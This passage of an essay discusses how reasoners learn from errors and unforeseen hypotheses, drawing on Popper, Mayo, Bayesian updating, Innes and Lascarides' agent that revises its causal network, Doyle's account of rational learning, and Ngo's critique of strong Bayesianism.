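The baker could find the fault because it was one of the three possibilities in the table. If the real cause had been something the baker had never heard of, such as a mould in the flour, the baker would have blamed the wrong steps.

The philosopher Karl Popper made errors central to his account of science. No number of observations can prove that a general law is true, but a single observation can contradict it. Popper therefore wanted scientists to propose bold theories that rule out a lot, try hard to refute them, and replace those that fail. However, a prediction normally depends on several assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false without showing which. This difficulty is usually named after the physicist Pierre Duhem.

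Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has a related account that puts more weight on the quality of the test. On her view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if false. For the forecaster who overlooked the spells in the weather, counting the days that repeated the previous day's weather was a severe test, unlike the weak test of counting wet days.

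Bayesians reply that testing is a kind of updating, and that their theory already explains why severe tests are better. Suppose the forecaster's model passes the wet-day test if between 450 and 550 of 1,000 days are wet. It would pass about 99.8 percent of the time if days are independent, and about 89 percent of the time if weather comes in spells. Passing therefore multiplies the odds in favour of independence by only 1.12. The model would almost never pass the other test if weather came in spells, so passing that test would multiply the odds by a number with about 70 digits.

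This account convincingly explains why we learn more from one test than another, but the calculation needs a rival hypothesis, and a forecaster who has never thought of spells has none. Failing the second test gives that forecaster a reason to look for another model but doesn't supply that model. Popper did not claim to explain how someone comes up with a new theory either. He thought that was a question for psychology, and that logic applies only once the theory exists.

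People, unlike ideal agents, also have a reason to commit to risky predictions in advance. If they wait until they know the result, they can easily persuade themselves that their theory predicted it. An ideal agent's credence in a result given a hypothesis is the same whether it works this out before or after seeing the result, so it gains nothing by committing early.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes learning in which new hypotheses come from another person. In its example, a barley farmer knows from several harvests which grain and fertiliser to use. One year many of the crops are deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus has infected them, that it spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide would prevent it. The farmer had never heard of the fungus or of fungicide. Innes and colleagues think the farmer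 was unlikely to discover either just by continuing to plant barley.

Their artificial agent represents its situation as a network of variables. Some are actions, such as the choice of fertiliser, and others are facts about the world, such as rainfall and yield. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and a further part of the network gives the reward. When the agent learns something new, it can change any of this, including the list of variables, according to four principles:

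- **Consistency:** the new network must obey the laws of probability and give a coherent ranking of outcomes.
- **Satisfaction:** it must allow for everything that the evidence has shown to be possible, however rare.
- **Minimality:** it should add a variable or an arrow only when the evidence justifies it.
- **Conservativity:** it should keep as much as possible of what the agent had already learned.

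Evidence can override the last two principles but not the first two. Without minimality and conservativity, the agent would have far too many networks to consider, because it could always add another variable.

The agent can't check its old harvests for fungus, because it didn't know to look for it at the time. It can infer that it never used fungicide, since Innes and colleagues assume that it can't perform an action by accident. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it started without some of the variables that mattered, while an agent that ignored the second principle did worse.

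These results depend on an expert who knows everything about the problem except what the agent is thinking, and who always gives sincere, correct and relevant advice. The agent's first network may be incomplete, but every variable in it must be real. The method applies only when each round is a separate decision. It shows how an agent can use a hypothesis that somebody else supplies, but it explains much less about how the first person to understand the fungus came up with that hypothesis.

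People may not adopt a new hypothesis even when it is correct. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba finds that people who compare their current model with competitors can keep some wrong models over the correct one, even with unlimited data. A simple wrong model that people hold with great confidence can be harder to dislodge than a complicated correct one.

### Changing how one thinks

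Some errors call for a new skill or method instead of a new belief. People who throw balls at a target while wearing glasses that shift their view sideways miss at first but hit it after some practice. When they take the glasses off, they miss on the other side, even though they know the glasses are gone, because practice has changed how they throw. Brissenden, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Errors of attention adaptively warp spatial cognition*, call this kind of adjustment to feedback "adaptation." They note that researchers have studied it extensively in movement but have little evidence on whether mental functions such as working memory adapt to errors in the same way.

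In *On Rationality and Learning*, Doyle (1988) proposes that to learn is to interpret experience by making rational changes to one's mental state or to how one's mind operates, so learning can change methods as well as beliefs. A change is rational if it has the highest expected utility given the learner's beliefs and preferences. Doyle argues against machine learning researchers who defined learning as building representations of experience. He points out that most experiences, such as seeing the shape of a 20,000th leaf, aren't worth representing.

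The same applies to conclusions that a learner works out. Suppose that finding an answer takes three minutes, and that storing it takes the equivalent of ten seconds in effort and clutter. Storing such answers is worthwhile only if the learner expects to use them more than once for every 18 stored. Doyle gives codes as an example of a conclusion well worth keeping. The key to a code may follow logically from the coded message and facts about numbers, but working it out would take so long that anyone who finds it has learned something. An ideal agent never faces such choices, because calculating and remembering take it no time or effort.

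What is worth learning also depends on the learner's aims. Someone who buys a camera usually wants to know how to take pictures with it and has no use for the theory of lenses. Getting better at a task usually helps, but Penelope in the *Odyssey* had good reason to weave slowly, because her suitors expected her to choose one of them when she finished.

Doyle's definition applies the ideal of maximising expected utility to the learner's own mind. This makes sense of many kinds of learning, but a learner can judge a change to its methods only with the methods it already has. The subjects who locked in their answers after a few rounds probably thought this was sensible, since they seemed to have nothing to learn from more feedback. Doyle doubts that decision theory could provide one procedure for all learning. Real learners often don't know the probabilities and utilities it requires, and their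 preferences conflict. For example, scientists want theories that are simple, general and powerful, but often have to give up some of one quality to get more of another.

It is also hard to tell whether someone has learned a better method or only a better answer. Esponda and colleagues ended their experiment with a new problem that had a different base rate and accuracy, and they gave everyone both figures. Subjects who had also been given the figures in the first problem did better on average than those who had learned only from outcomes. Some of them had apparently understood what was wrong with their first answer, although some base-rate neglect remained. The other group had come closer to 41 percent in the first problem, but knowing that number didn't help them solve the second.

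In *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023) studied a simpler principle, that a positive signal should raise one's credence and a negative one should lower it. Most subjects violated it at first but learned to follow it from feedback. When the numbers changed, only half of those who had learned it still followed it.

### Does the ideal explain real thinking?

An ideal agent already does everything that these learners find difficult, and Richard Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that it tells us little about how they learn. He rejects the view that the ideal Bayesian should guide how we think about less capable reasoners, but he does not object to Bayesian methods in statistics.

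Ngo compares the ideal rational agent to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that consists only of a giant table. In his version, the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur in the next million years. Blockhead would act perfectly during that time without doing anything like thinking, so studying it would not tell us how thinking works. Ngo thinks an agent with Solomonoff's prior has a similar problem, because it simulates every possible universe, which is different from reasoning and gives similar results only in the limit.

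Ngo also imagines a literal-minded student, Alice, who tries to become more like the ideal. She suggests ignoring old evidence, because an ideal agent has already taken it into account. She then proposes considering every sceptical hypothesis, describing the whole universe in each one, and calculating her credences to many decimal places. Her teacher calls each idea impractical or silly. That leaves advice such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, which Ngo thinks we could justify just as well without the ideal. He suspects, with less confidence, that a similar argument applies to logical inductors.

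Several readers replied that idealised limits are useful throughout science. One compared the ideal to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. A good engine designer should know its equations, even though they won't make a car go faster by themselves. Another reader, while working on a company's spelling and grammar checker, realised that its tangled code was in effect combining a prior with evidence. Two exponents in the formula differed, seemingly for no good reason. The reader investigated and found that some of the test data had also been used for training. Correcting this improved the program. This is only one person's story, but the reader used the theory to find a mistake that others had missed.

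Ngo agreed that limits are often useful, but said we have to check this in each new field. For example, the methods that are theoretically fastest for multiplying extremely large matrices are impractical for the sizes people actually use.

The comparison with the Carnot engine is fair when the problem is well defined. A heat engine that works between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 40 percent of its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine reaches 30 percent knows how much it could improve. Similarly, the ideal answer of 41 percent shows that subjects who said 54 percent were still 13 points too high. It also explains why a table of frequencies helped them, since the frequencies approach 41 percent as the rounds accumulate. But it doesn't explain why so many of them stopped looking, or why a short message that they were wrong helped so much. Before the neighbour mentioned the fungus,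 the barley farmer had no list of hypotheses from which anyone could have calculated the ideal answer.
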